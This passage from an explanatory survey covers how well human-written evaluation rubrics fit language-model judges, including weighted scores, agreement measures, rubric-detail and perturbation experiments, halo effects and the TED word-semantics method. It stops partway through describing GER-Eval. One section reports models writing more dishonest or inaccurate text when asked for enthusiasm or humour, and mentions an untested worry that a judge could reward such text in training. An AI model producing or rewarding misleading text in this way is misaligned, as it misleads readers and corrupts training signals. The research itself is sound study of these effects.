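# How well human-written evaluation criteria match the way language models represent quality

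## Written criteria, model judges and hidden states

Summaries, translations and chatbot replies can't be checked against a single right answer. Evaluators instead break quality into named criteria such as coherence or fluency, describe each in a sentence or two, and ask people to score texts against the descriptions. Since about 2023, researchers have handed much of this scoring to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They do this partly to save money. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) puts the cost of scoring 1,600 summaries at $3.20 with a model and 10 to 20 times that with human scorers. The models are mostly given the same descriptions, which people wrote for other people and which may not suit a model.

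### Criteria and rubrics

A criterion is a named quality for judging a text, with a description and a scale. A rubric is a set of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "rubric" to educational measurement and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a mark for each quality, and an atomic rubric lists small statements that a rater can only mark true or false.

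The best-known analytic rubric for summaries comes from Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*. Raters scored each summary of a news article from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- Coherence: the quality of all the sentences taken together. The summary should build from one sentence to the next and not be "a heap of related information".
- Consistency: factual agreement with the article. Every statement must follow from the source, and raters mark down invented facts.
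- Fluency: the quality of the individual sentences, which should be free of formatting problems, capitalisation errors and bad grammar.
- Relevance: the choice of content. The summary should hold only important information, and raters mark down repetition and excess.

Sixteen summarisation systems each summarised the same 100 articles. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written papers on summarisation scored every summary, producing 12,800 sets of ratings. One summary, about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, got its facts right but contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

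Researchers write most such criteria, and domain experts write them where the subject demands it. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Criteria stay fixed once written, partly because work on that scale is expensive and partly because ratings apply only to the wording that raters used. If someone rewrites the definition of coherence, a new round of rating is needed before anyone can compare systems again. Researchers therefore reuse old wording. Fabbri and colleagues took much of their coherence and fluency text from the 2005 guidelines of the Document Understanding Conference, a series of summarisation contests. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) then gave GPT-4 the same coherence definition, word for word, that had been written for human assessors eighteen years earlier.

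Criteria reused for a new task may also fit it badly. *From NLG Evaluation to Modern Student Assessment in the Era of ChatGPT* (Hämäläinen and Leiviskä, 2025) describes an earlier survey of ten randomly chosen papers from a leading language-processing conference. The stated problem, the method and the questions to human raters matched in only one paper. The sample is small, but the mismatches arose in human evaluation, before any model judge was involved.

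### How a model judge produces a score

A model judge is a language model prompted to score a text or choose the better of two, and its verdict is that score or choice. In G-EVAL, the prompt contains a short introduction to the task, the criterion with its description and scale, a list of evaluation steps, the article and its summary, and a form ending in "Coherence:". People write the introduction and the criterion. The model drafts the steps beforehand (read the article, compare the summary with it, assign a score), and the researchers add them to the prompt.

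The model then fills in the blank. A language model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits, and at every point it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. Ordinary software takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Liu and colleagues saw two drawbacks in using the digit as it came. For some tasks one digit, such as 3 on a five-point scale, dominated whatever the text. The models also gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. The remedy was to use the probabilities themselves and take a weighted mean:

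score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(n) × n

Suppose a judge using a four-point scale assigns probability 0.1 to score 1, 0.2 to score 2, 0.5 to score 3 and 0.2 to score 4. The weighted score is 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.8. For another text, the same judge might assign 0.1 to score 2, 0.5 to score 3 and 0.4 to score 4, which gives 3.3. Taking the most probable score would give both texts a 3.

The model usually gives some probability to tokens that are not scores, and the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) corrects for that by dividing each score's probability by the total over all the scores. For example, raw values of 0.08, 0.16, 0.40 and 0.16 add up to 0.8, and dividing each by 0.8 gives the figures above. When a company does not release the probabilities, as with GPT-4 in 2023, one can estimate them by sampling repeatedly. Liu and colleagues drew 20 answers per text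 and counted how often each score came up. Researchers still weight scores by their probabilities. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o scores answers from 0 to 100 in this way, so a 60% probability of "30" and a 40% probability of "40" yield 34.

A weighted score is finer than a single digit, but it depends on everything that shaped the probabilities, including text unrelated to quality. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, kept the prompt, model and random seed the same and changed only the output format, from a small structured record to a bare digit. The judge gave the same verdict in both formats on 47.2% of 500 items.

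### Hidden states and directions

To get from the prompt to the probabilities, the model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The vectors at each layer between input and output are the model's hidden states. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta whose parameters anyone can download, has 80 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 8,192 numbers. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one stored vector per token and converts the results into probabilities. A score from 1 to 5 therefore captures only a small part of what the model has computed about a text.

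Engineers don't decide what any of the 8,192 numbers in the hidden state stands for, so researchers look for a linear direction, a list of weights as long as the hidden state. To measure how far a state lies along that direction, they multiply each of its numbers by the matching weight and add up the results. With three numbers instead of thousands, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives a state of (2, −1, 0.5) the value 1.6 and a state of (0.5, 3, 0.5) the value 0.7. If texts that people call coherent mostly have high values on some direction and incoherent ones have low values, the hidden states separate the two groups. A small classifier, called a probe, can find such a direction from examples. This requires access to the model's internals, which a commercial service that returns only text does not provide.

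### Measures of agreement

Any comparison of a judge with people needs a number for how closely the two match, and studies differ in the one they report.

- Accuracy is the share of texts on which the verdict equals the human label.
- Spearman correlation compares how two sets of scores rank the same texts, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse.
- The intraclass correlation, or ICC, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between texts and how much from differences between raters, with 1 meaning that the raters are interchangeable.
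- Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa discount the matches that raters would reach by luck, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Accuracy, Spearman correlation and the ICC can give very different results for the same judge. If a person gives four texts scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, accuracy is zero and Spearman correlation is 1. The ICC, in the version that compares single ratings and penalises a constant gap, is about 0.77. How good the judge is depends on whether the user wants a ranking or a mark.

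G-EVAL with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the expert ratings in SummEval, the best result at the time. Weighting scores by their probability contributed little, since the correlation was 0.502 without it. The weighting helped the weaker GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

### Three questions about fit

One possible explanation for why the correlations are not higher is that the criteria do not match how models represent quality. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) write that human rubrics are often "static and misaligned with how models internally represent language quality". The history of the coherence definition supports "static". The rest of the claim is about hidden states, but their experiments, in which five models wrote and applied their own criteria, used only services that returned text, not hidden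 states. Their abstract states the misalignment as a fact, while their introduction says only that rubrics "may not align" with the model's internal representation, which is as much as the evidence supports. The claim also combines three questions that need separate tests.

A researcher can test whether people and models name the same criteria by asking a model to list the criteria for a task and comparing its list with the human one. This test is the easiest to run but the least informative, because a model whose training text included evaluation guidelines can list "coherence" regardless of how it applies that criterion.

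A test of whether people and models mean the same thing by a criterion's name has to look at which texts score high under that criterion, and at whether adding the word to a prompt changes a model's output in the way people expect. Even written definitions can differ under the same name. SummEval's definition of relevance requires a summary to include only important information, while the definition that *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* gives its judge requires "all and only the important aspects". A very short summary that leaves out a main point clearly breaks the second definition, but it is less clear whether it breaks the first.

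To test whether a model's hidden states separate good text from bad the way people do, researchers need texts that people have already rated, the hidden states those texts produce, and a check on whether some direction in those states orders the texts as the raters did. The texts have to be chosen carefully, because if the good ones are also longer, a direction that tracks length will look like one that tracks quality.

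A model's stated criteria, its scores and its hidden states can differ from one another in any combination. A model may list the human criteria but apply them oddly. Its hidden states may separate good summaries from bad ones even though it scores nearly every summary 3, in which case a new rubric would be the wrong fix.

### How far human ratings can serve as the standard

All these tests take human judgement as the reference, and human judges often disagree. Fabbri and colleagues measured chance-corrected agreement of 0.49 among their crowd workers and 0.41 among their experts. The experts reached 0.71 only in a second round, when they could see one another's scores and reviewed large differences. Average crowd and expert scores were almost uncorrelated, although both groups had the same instructions and the same four criterion names. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summarisation in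 several languages, found near-zero agreement on the four SummEval criteria and kept only coherence and consistency.

One problem with human ratings is that raters' overall impression of an answer affects their marks on separate criteria. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* by showing raters an answer that the same system had written to a different question. Such an answer is less relevant but no less factually accurate, yet raters also marked it down for factual errors. The researchers also had one group mark specific errors and another give overall scores, and found that refusals to answer weighed most in the overall score while factual errors weighed much less. In a further experiment, they used hidden instructions to make the systems write either confidently or cautiously. Compared with the researchers' own careful annotation, crowd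 workers missed more factual errors in the confident answers than in the cautious ones. A model judge that checked facts strictly would correctly disagree with these crowd workers.

Raters can also be consistent and still measure different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater might take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. Repeating the question does not expose this, since each rater answers consistently. Inconsistent raters can have a large effect on the reference labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority label flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

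A model judge's measured agreement with humans also depends partly on who the human raters are. Jha took 2,885 pairs of answers on which two crowd workers agreed with each other and two experts agreed with each other. The crowd workers and experts still gave different labels to 23.6% of the pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Three model judges all matched the crowd workers more often than the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

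A judge's agreement with people is therefore best compared with people's agreement with one another. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who relabelled preference pairs matched the original human labels on 81% of the objective items and 76% of the subjective ones, so a judge at 80% would do about as well as a person. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge reached a kappa of 0.71 with human raters, who reached 0.76 with one another. Those figures come from only 90 responses, and kappa for individual pairs of people ranged from 0.63 to 0.93.

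It also helps to separate the items on which people agree from those on which they disagree, as *Beyond correlation* (2024) does, because one overall correlation can hide where a judge goes wrong. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. On a two-way label, the judge matched the most common human answer 75.5% of the time where two of the five raters agreed, and 80% of the time where three or four did.

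Model judges can differ from human raters even when the humans agree with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters scored 300 answers with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967 and an ICC of 0.996 for their pooled scores. Because the raters were so consistent, the substantial disagreement between them and two model judges must come mainly from the judges.

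## How a model judge interprets a written criterion

A model judge given a definition of coherence may return a 4 based on coherence, grammar or general polish, and the score alone doesn't show which. Researchers can test how a model applies a criterion without access to its hidden states by rewording the criterion, making a text worse in one known way, or asking the model to write text that meets the criterion.

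### Adding detail to the prompt

If a rubric changes what a model does by default, a fuller rubric should bring the model's scores closer to human ones. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Evaluator* with seven models and three increasingly detailed prompts. With the generic prompt, the model gives a quality score between 1 (bad) and 5 (very good). The next prompt adds only the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality". The full rubric also defines the criterion, in this example as how far a story obeys common sense, and describes each score, from a story "full of absurd things" at 1 to one that makes complete sense at 5.

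They also used a score that involves no instructions at all. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. The model goes through the text token by token, and at each point one looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A four-token text with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has a perplexity of about 2.8, equivalent to choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. Text that resembles the training data tends to have low perplexity. If perplexity matches human ratings as well as a score from a model prompted with the rubric does, the rubric probably adds little.

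The test covered eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria. It measured agreement by Pearson correlation, which is like Spearman correlation but uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks.

| Model | Generic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
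| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, giving the name of the criterion raised the correlation by 0.054, and adding the definition and score descriptions raised it by another 0.001. Phi-3 did worse with the full rubric than with the name alone. Only the two smallest models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained much from the definition and score descriptions, and Mistral's perplexity still had a higher correlation than any of its prompted scores. The same was true of Prometheus-2, a model trained specifically for evaluation (0.333 for perplexity against 0.266 with the full rubric).

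These averages hide large differences between criteria. On fluency, perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.430, while the model's scores reached at most 0.314 with any of the three prompts. On readability the gap was wider, 0.731 against at most 0.341. For qualities like these, the model's probabilities match human ratings better than its scores do, and a better definition of the criterion does not close the gap.

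Detailed rubrics helped most with unusual criteria. On a set of stories called TheNextChapter, whose raters scored qualities such as logicality and relatedness, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.273 with the criterion's name and 0.340 with the full rubric. It rose from 0.294 to 0.392 on step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems, and from 0.486 to 0.928 for harmlessness. Perplexity reached 1.000 for harmlessness, which Murugadoss and colleagues attribute to safety training, though a correlation that high probably comes from very few answers.

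To score logical correctness, a judge has to know whether a solution is right. GPT-4's scores correlated with human scores at 0.68, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B. Every model except GPT-4 mostly gave high marks to wrong solutions, and rewording the criterion is unlikely to fix that.

GPT-4 Turbo's flat result has two possible explanations. The model may already apply the criteria much as their writers intended, which is how Murugadoss and colleagues interpret the result, or it may apply its own standard regardless of the rubric. Correlation with human ratings can't show which is right, because an ordinary rubric describes roughly what a model would reward anyway.

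Reversing a rubric so that it asks for the opposite could test whether a judge follows the wording, since a judge that does should nearly always switch its verdict. The wording may also affect a judge in unintended ways. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines whether the text of a rubric can help predict the verdict regardless of what the answer contains, and connects this to earlier findings that language models often rely on superficial word cues instead of the intended meaning.

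### Rewording and locking the rubric

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that a model judge's scores also shift when the score descriptions appear in a different order or the scores have different labels. It recommends less common layouts, such as listing the best score first or using letters or Roman numerals instead of digits.

Model judges score some criteria much less reliably than others. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) borrows a method from exam design to estimate how much of the variation in a judge's scores reflects steady differences between texts. A common minimum for this figure is 0.7. On a set of conversations called TopicalChat, naturalness, coherence and engagingness scored between 0.70 and 0.87, but understandability scored only 0.34 to 0.53, whichever model did the judging. Reliability for the same criterion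 also varied between datasets, with coherence scoring only 0.40 to 0.68 on HelpSteer-2, a set of chatbot answers. The study suggests that the way the prompt specifies the criterion may be part of the cause.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the instability to the model interpreting the rubric afresh for every text. In its system, RULERS, the model interprets the human rubric once, turning it into a checklist grouped by trait, with a description of each score level and rules for the evidence each item needs. The software saves this version with a fingerprint that would reveal any change, and uses it for every text in the task. For each item, the judge marks 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites passages, which the software checks against the text where it can.

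The trait score is the sum of the marks divided by the highest possible sum, then rescaled to the trait's range and rounded. For example, if the judge marks a trait's four items 2, 1, 2 and 0, the total is 5 out of a possible 8, or 0.625. On a scale from 1 to 6, this becomes 1 + 0.625 × 5 ≈ 4.1, which rounds to 4. The results are then adjusted to the human scale using 200 texts that people have scored.

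Hong and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large misses more than small ones. With GPT-4o-mini judging student essays, prompting with the raw rubric gave 0.458 and RULERS gave 0.708. Part of the gain comes from the final adjustment, since applying it to the raw-rubric scores raised agreement from 0.458 to 0.541. Locking the rubric contributed less than the system's design might suggest. When the judge interpreted the raw rubric at scoring time, with the other stages unchanged, agreement on essays fell only to 0.677, a drop smaller than the margin of error. On WebNLG, a set of short texts generated from structured data, it fell further, from 0.614 to 0.548. Removing any one of the three stages lowered agreement on essays by at most about 0.05, so no single stage explains the gain.

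The clearer benefit of locking the rubric is stability. Hong and colleagues tested each method with the criteria in reverse order and with the rubric paraphrased. RULERS stayed fairly steady, while methods that depend on the raw rubric tended to shift more, except where the rubric was short and simple. But a model writes the checklist, so an error in it affects every text the same way. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the locked version of a vague rubric may also be vague.

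Agreement between judges can also come from a rubric's headings alone. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored texts that 32 models had written for 100 tasks. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the correlation between their scores was only about 0.24. Giving them the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) without shared definitions restored 62% of the total agreement. This is agreement among models, not with people, but it fits the GPT-4 Turbo result above, where the name of the criterion accounted for nearly all of the effect.

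According to *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), model judges that rely on a rubric become more likely to overlook qualities it leaves out, including ones they might otherwise have noticed. The paper calls this a criteria loophole. Song and colleagues had judges score an investment pitch for a school-tutoring company in China, a business the government had banned in 2021. The original criteria did not mention legality. Gemini scored the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. When the judges had to write down what they knew about the field before scoring, Claude's score dropped to 6.5 and Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

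Two judges can also give the same score for different reasons. In *Beyond Agreement*, Cotoranu (2026) compared two cybersecurity experts with two model judges on 71 short technical explanations, using the same rubric. The models' written justifications were closer to each other in meaning than the experts' were, and the experts' reasons varied even where their ratings matched. A study of four judges can't show much about models or experts in general, but it suggests that matching scores are weak evidence of a shared interpretation.

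### Damaging one quality at a time

A more direct test is to make a text worse in one respect and see which scores fall. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They had noticed that GPT-3.5's scores on the four SummEval criteria correlated with one another far more than the experts' scores did. GPT-3.5's scores for one criterion sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different criterion better than the experts' scores for the same criterion.

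They first read about 300 papers and arranged 11 common criteria in a tree, with coherence under readability, for example, and non-contradiction under faithfulness. A defect should lower a text's score only on the criterion it violates and on the broader criteria above it. They designed 18 kinds of damage, wrote examples by hand, and had GPT-4 apply each kind to 1,000 texts.

One of these texts is a summary of a chat in which Josh wants to buy a tablet and Brian recommends other brands over Apple. The version with spelling errors contains "kno" and "wwill". In the version with a contradiction, Brian calls Apple the best brand. The version with reordered sentences begins with Josh planning to phone Brian and ends with Josh wanting a tablet. Forty annotators then judged, on a sample, which criteria each kind of damage should affect. With detailed definitions, their judgements matched the tree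 94.4% of the time.

The table gives the average drop in GPT-3.5's score, on a five-point scale, for four kinds of damage.

| Damage | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Contradicted facts | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Sentences out of order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
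| Sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

GPT-3.5's scores for summaries depended heavily on grammar and on agreement with the source, whatever criterion the prompt named. Contradicting a fact lowered a summary's grammar score by 2.78 points, although its grammar was fine. Spelling mistakes lowered the coherence score by more than a point, while putting the sentences in the wrong order lowered it by 0.15. The scores barely changed in response to damage to coherence and informativeness, which people said should matter.

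Hu and colleagues tried five descriptions of each criterion, from the bare term to a definition with a line for every score, and GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same under all of them. They concluded that it relied mainly on the term. A detailed definition helped only with non-hallucination, a term that evaluators seldom use. The human annotators, who had little experience of this kind of evaluation, responded to differences in the definitions.

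Hu and colleagues found the same oversensitivity to grammar and contradiction when they left the criterion empty, so the model seems to evaluate this way by default, and the criterion does not override it. Telling the model to consider only the given criterion led to small, unstable improvements. Having it list errors first, check its own evaluation or read the definitions of the other criteria did not reliably help either.

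GPT-4 noticed the intended damage more often than GPT-3.5 but was worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged, so we can't assume that better models avoid the problem. All three models are now old, however, and their figures can't be taken to represent current ones. The test shows how a judge reacts to defects in otherwise good texts, not how it ranks texts that differ in many ways at once. People checked only a sample of the damaged texts, so some may have had unintended defects.

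Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality in question unchanged and change it when a minimal edit changes that quality. Measuring agreement with human labels tests neither requirement. The researchers found that a simple predictor using only surface form reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets. On one of these, MT-Bench, a widely used set of human votes on chatbot answers, it matched 67.4% of the votes, so a judge could agree with people there about two times in three without applying any criterion.

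### Halo effects between criteria

Human raters confuse criteria too, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers did when they marked off-topic answers down for factual errors. Edward Thorndike documented this kind of spillover, known as the halo effect, in 1920. So correlations between a model judge's scores on different criteria show that it has a problem with a criterion only if they are stronger than the correlations between people's scores.

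This is hard to measure because essays with good organisation usually have good grammar as well, so even a perfect rater's marks for the two would correlate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 model judges on essay scoring, separates this correlation from the judge's halo effect with a statistical model that predicts every mark from estimates of the essay's quality and the rater's severity. The residual is the part of a mark that these two estimates don't explain. If a judge's residuals for grammar tend to be high when its residuals for organisation are high, that correlation is the residual halo.

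Before this correction, the judges' trait scores correlated with one another at 0.48 to 0.79, and those of human raters on one set of essays at 0.54 to 0.74. Neither range is evidence of halo by itself. After the correction, the judges' average residual halo was 0.264, with individual judges between 0.15 and 0.49, compared with a human baseline of 0.148. The researchers had announced in advance that they would count a gap of more than 0.10 as a finding, and the judges' average exceeded that threshold by 0.016. Only five of the 12 judges exceeded it individually, and four showed more halo than the human raters with the strongest halo.

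A further check undermined even that result. The same human raters showed a residual halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model was fitted to human scores alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it was fitted to human and model scores together. The study concludes that comparisons across different calibrations are uninterpretable, including its own pre-registered one. Model judges do show a halo, but it is still unclear whether it is larger than people's. Hu and colleagues' result does not depend on this kind of statistical model, because they knew which quality they had damaged.

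Judges also tend to give similar scores on different criteria when one prompt contains several, which *Curse of Knowledge* reports and calls criteria entanglement. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related effect, in which the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt even though the answer stays the same. The usual remedy is to ask about one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method for that reason, and runs the whole rubric at once only to compare its judges with systems that work that way.

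Asking about each criterion separately keeps the other criteria from influencing the verdict, but the model's default standard can still influence it. When Hu and colleagues had models score one criterion at a time, a false statement still lowered the marks for grammar.

### What a word does to a model's writing

A model that confuses criteria may still define each of them correctly, since definitions are common in its training text. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) therefore ignores definitions and measures a word's operational semantics, which is how the model's output changes when the word appears in the prompt. Its method, TED (thesaurus error detector), builds one thesaurus from the model's behaviour and another from people's expectations, then looks for contradictions between them.

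1. Encode each word. The model writes a text from a prompt such as "write an enthusiastic article about cats". TED then returns to the plain prompt, "write an article about cats", and computes which change in the vector of the user's first token would make the enthusiastic article more probable. This is a gradient: a list with one number for every entry in the vector, giving how fast the log-probability of the article rises as that entry increases. In symbols, e(w) = ∇ log p(o_w | x), where x is the plain prompt and o_w is the text the model wrote with the word w. TED averages the result over 100 prompts.
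2. Compare the words. TED takes the cosine similarity of two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. For Llama 3 8B, a value of at least 0.98 counts as similar and a value below −0.5 as dissimilar. For Mistral 7B the limits are 0.93 and −0.1. TED ignores everything in between.
3. Ask people. Ten annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk said whether they would expect a request for one quality to bring the other with it. They labelled only the 1,260 pairs, out of 27,084, that TED had marked as similar or dissimilar. Three annotators saw each pair, and an answer counted only if all three agreed.
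4. Find the clashes. If the model treats two words as similar and people do not expect them to go together, TED reports an unexpected side effect. In the reverse case, where people expect a connection and the model's gradients point apart, it reports an inadequate update.

Real gradients have thousands of entries, but this example uses three words with two invented entries each to show the procedure. Suppose "enthusiastic" has the gradient (4, 3), "dishonest" has (5, 3) and "lively" has (−3, 1). The cosine for the first two is (4 × 5 + 3 × 3) divided by the product of their lengths, 5 and 5.83, or 0.99. Applying Llama's limits to the three pairs gives these results:

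| Pair | Cosine | Model | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enthusiastic, dishonest | 0.99 | similar | not expected | unexpected side effect |
| enthusiastic, lively | −0.57 | dissimilar | expected | inadequate update |
| lively, dishonest | −0.65 | dissimilar | not expected | no clash |

Jones and colleagues tested whether the predicted clashes occurred. For inference steering, where a user asks for a certain kind of text, the model wrote each piece once with the word in the prompt and once without it. GPT-4 then judged whether the version written with the word was, for example, more dishonest. A pair's success rate is the share of 100 prompts on which GPT-4 judged that it was. For output editing, the model revised its own answers to ethical questions to fit the word. The baseline also used pairs that people did not expect to go together, but chose them without the model's gradients.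 Because GPT-4 was choosing between two texts, a pair with no real connection would succeed about half the time.

In their introduction, Jones and colleagues report that 23% of TED's pairs had a success rate of at least 90% when steering Llama 3 8B, against 0% for the baseline. Their results list those figures under output editing, with another language model standing in for the human annotators. For steering, the share of pairs that reached 90% was 40% with the language model as annotator, against 6.7% for the baseline, and 56.7% with the human thesaurus, against 10%. Each percentage comes from about 30 pairs.

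Asking Llama 3 8B for "enthusiastic" text made the text more "dishonest" 97% of the time, and asking for "humorous" text made it more "inaccurate" every time. In one example, the prompt asked for an article on the latest findings of the James Webb Space Telescope. The plain version gave a sober overview, while the enthusiastic one announced "mind-boggling" new results, including water vapour on Mars as a possible sign of life. Some other examples look less alarming. "Playful" text was also found to be more "unpleasant", but the article illustrating this was about wildlife photography and told photographers not to sneak up on animals like ninjas. These rates show how often a text had more of the second trait, not how much more.

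The results also depend on GPT-4's understanding of words like "dishonest", which is itself in question. Jones and colleagues compared 200 of its judgements with those of three people per example. All three people agreed on 75% of the examples, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 97% of those. This is reassuring for clear cases, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 did on the 25% where people disagreed.

TED measures how a model writes, which may differ from how it scores text as a judge. A model may exaggerate when asked for enthusiasm and still mark exaggeration down when asked to score honesty. Jones and colleagues raise the possibility that a model judge would rate dishonest text as enthusiastic and so reinforce dishonest writing in training, but they did not test it. Their two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, date from 2023 and 2024 and were small even then, so the particular word pairs are probably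 weak evidence about current models. The method works on any model whose gradients a researcher can compute.

### Research proposals and expert judgement

Some expert judgements are hard to put into criteria. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to evaluate 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then tested whether models preferred the same ones. The researchers gave one score for the problem, research question and deliverable, another for the approach, and an overall score from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a proposal like a typical language model's, and a 5 meant one like a full-time AI safety researcher's. Because these definitions compare proposals rather than describe them, they are useful only to a rater who already knows what a good researcher's proposal looks like.

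Four researchers scored every group of three proposals. At first they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from one person misreading the text. Among the revised judgements in which researchers reported strong confidence, agreement was 68%. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which the confident rater's scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimated human agreement at 77% on the remaining 92 pairs, and at 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

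The August 2026 models had the same rubric as the researchers. The best, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, and the weakest did so about 41% of the time. Baig and colleagues count only Fable 5 as better than chance, and only narrowly. Because there were just 92 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. Without the rubric, Fable 5 scored 46%. The rubric helped it much more than detailed rubrics helped GPT-4 Turbo judge ordinary text quality, which fits the pattern that written criteria help most where a model's defaults are furthest from what people want.

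Each proposal answered a question about a research problem. The rubric told raters not to focus on how well it did so, but the models' explanations suggest that they focused on this anyway in 42% of comparisons between proposals for the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so its overall accuracy of 60% means it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. These numbers are very small, but Hu and colleagues found a similar failure, in which models did not reliably ignore something they were explicitly told to ignore.

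A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. Before the discussion, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. The labels therefore record quick expert impressions, which discussion and filtering made more consistent. They do not show which proposals would have led to good research.

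Models look better on tasks where results can settle the matter. *TasteVal* (2026) gave 20 models and 24 researchers the same fixed problems in AI research and measured how well each group designed experiments and drew conclusions from them. At a budget of 40 GPU-hours, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the expert baseline. This doesn't contradict *TASTE*, because the tasks are easy to verify and do not include choosing the problem. But it does mean a model can disagree with experts about proposals and still have sound judgement about experiments.

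In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal and the current results, had them choose what to pursue next, and compared the choices with the directions the human authors had written. They did not treat those directions as correct. The differences between the models' choices and the human authors' directions largely persisted when the researchers varied the prompt and when they framed the question around the human authors' preferences, and some of them appeared in more than one model.

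## Criteria that models write for themselves

Models tend to apply human criteria by their own standards, so a rubric they write themselves might suit them better. Siro and colleagues tested this idea with a procedure called GER-Eval (Generating Evaluation Rubrics for Evaluation). Their claim that human rubrics don't match how models represent quality comes from this experiment.

### The GER-Eval procedure

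1. Write the criteria. The model reads a task description from the dataset's original paper and lists criteria for judging the output, each with a name, a description and a scale. The prompt has three versions. One contains only the description, another adds sample inputs such as news articles, and the last pairs each input with one output that people rated highly and one that they rated poorly.
2. Write the instructions. For each criterion, the model drafts a few lines on how to score it.
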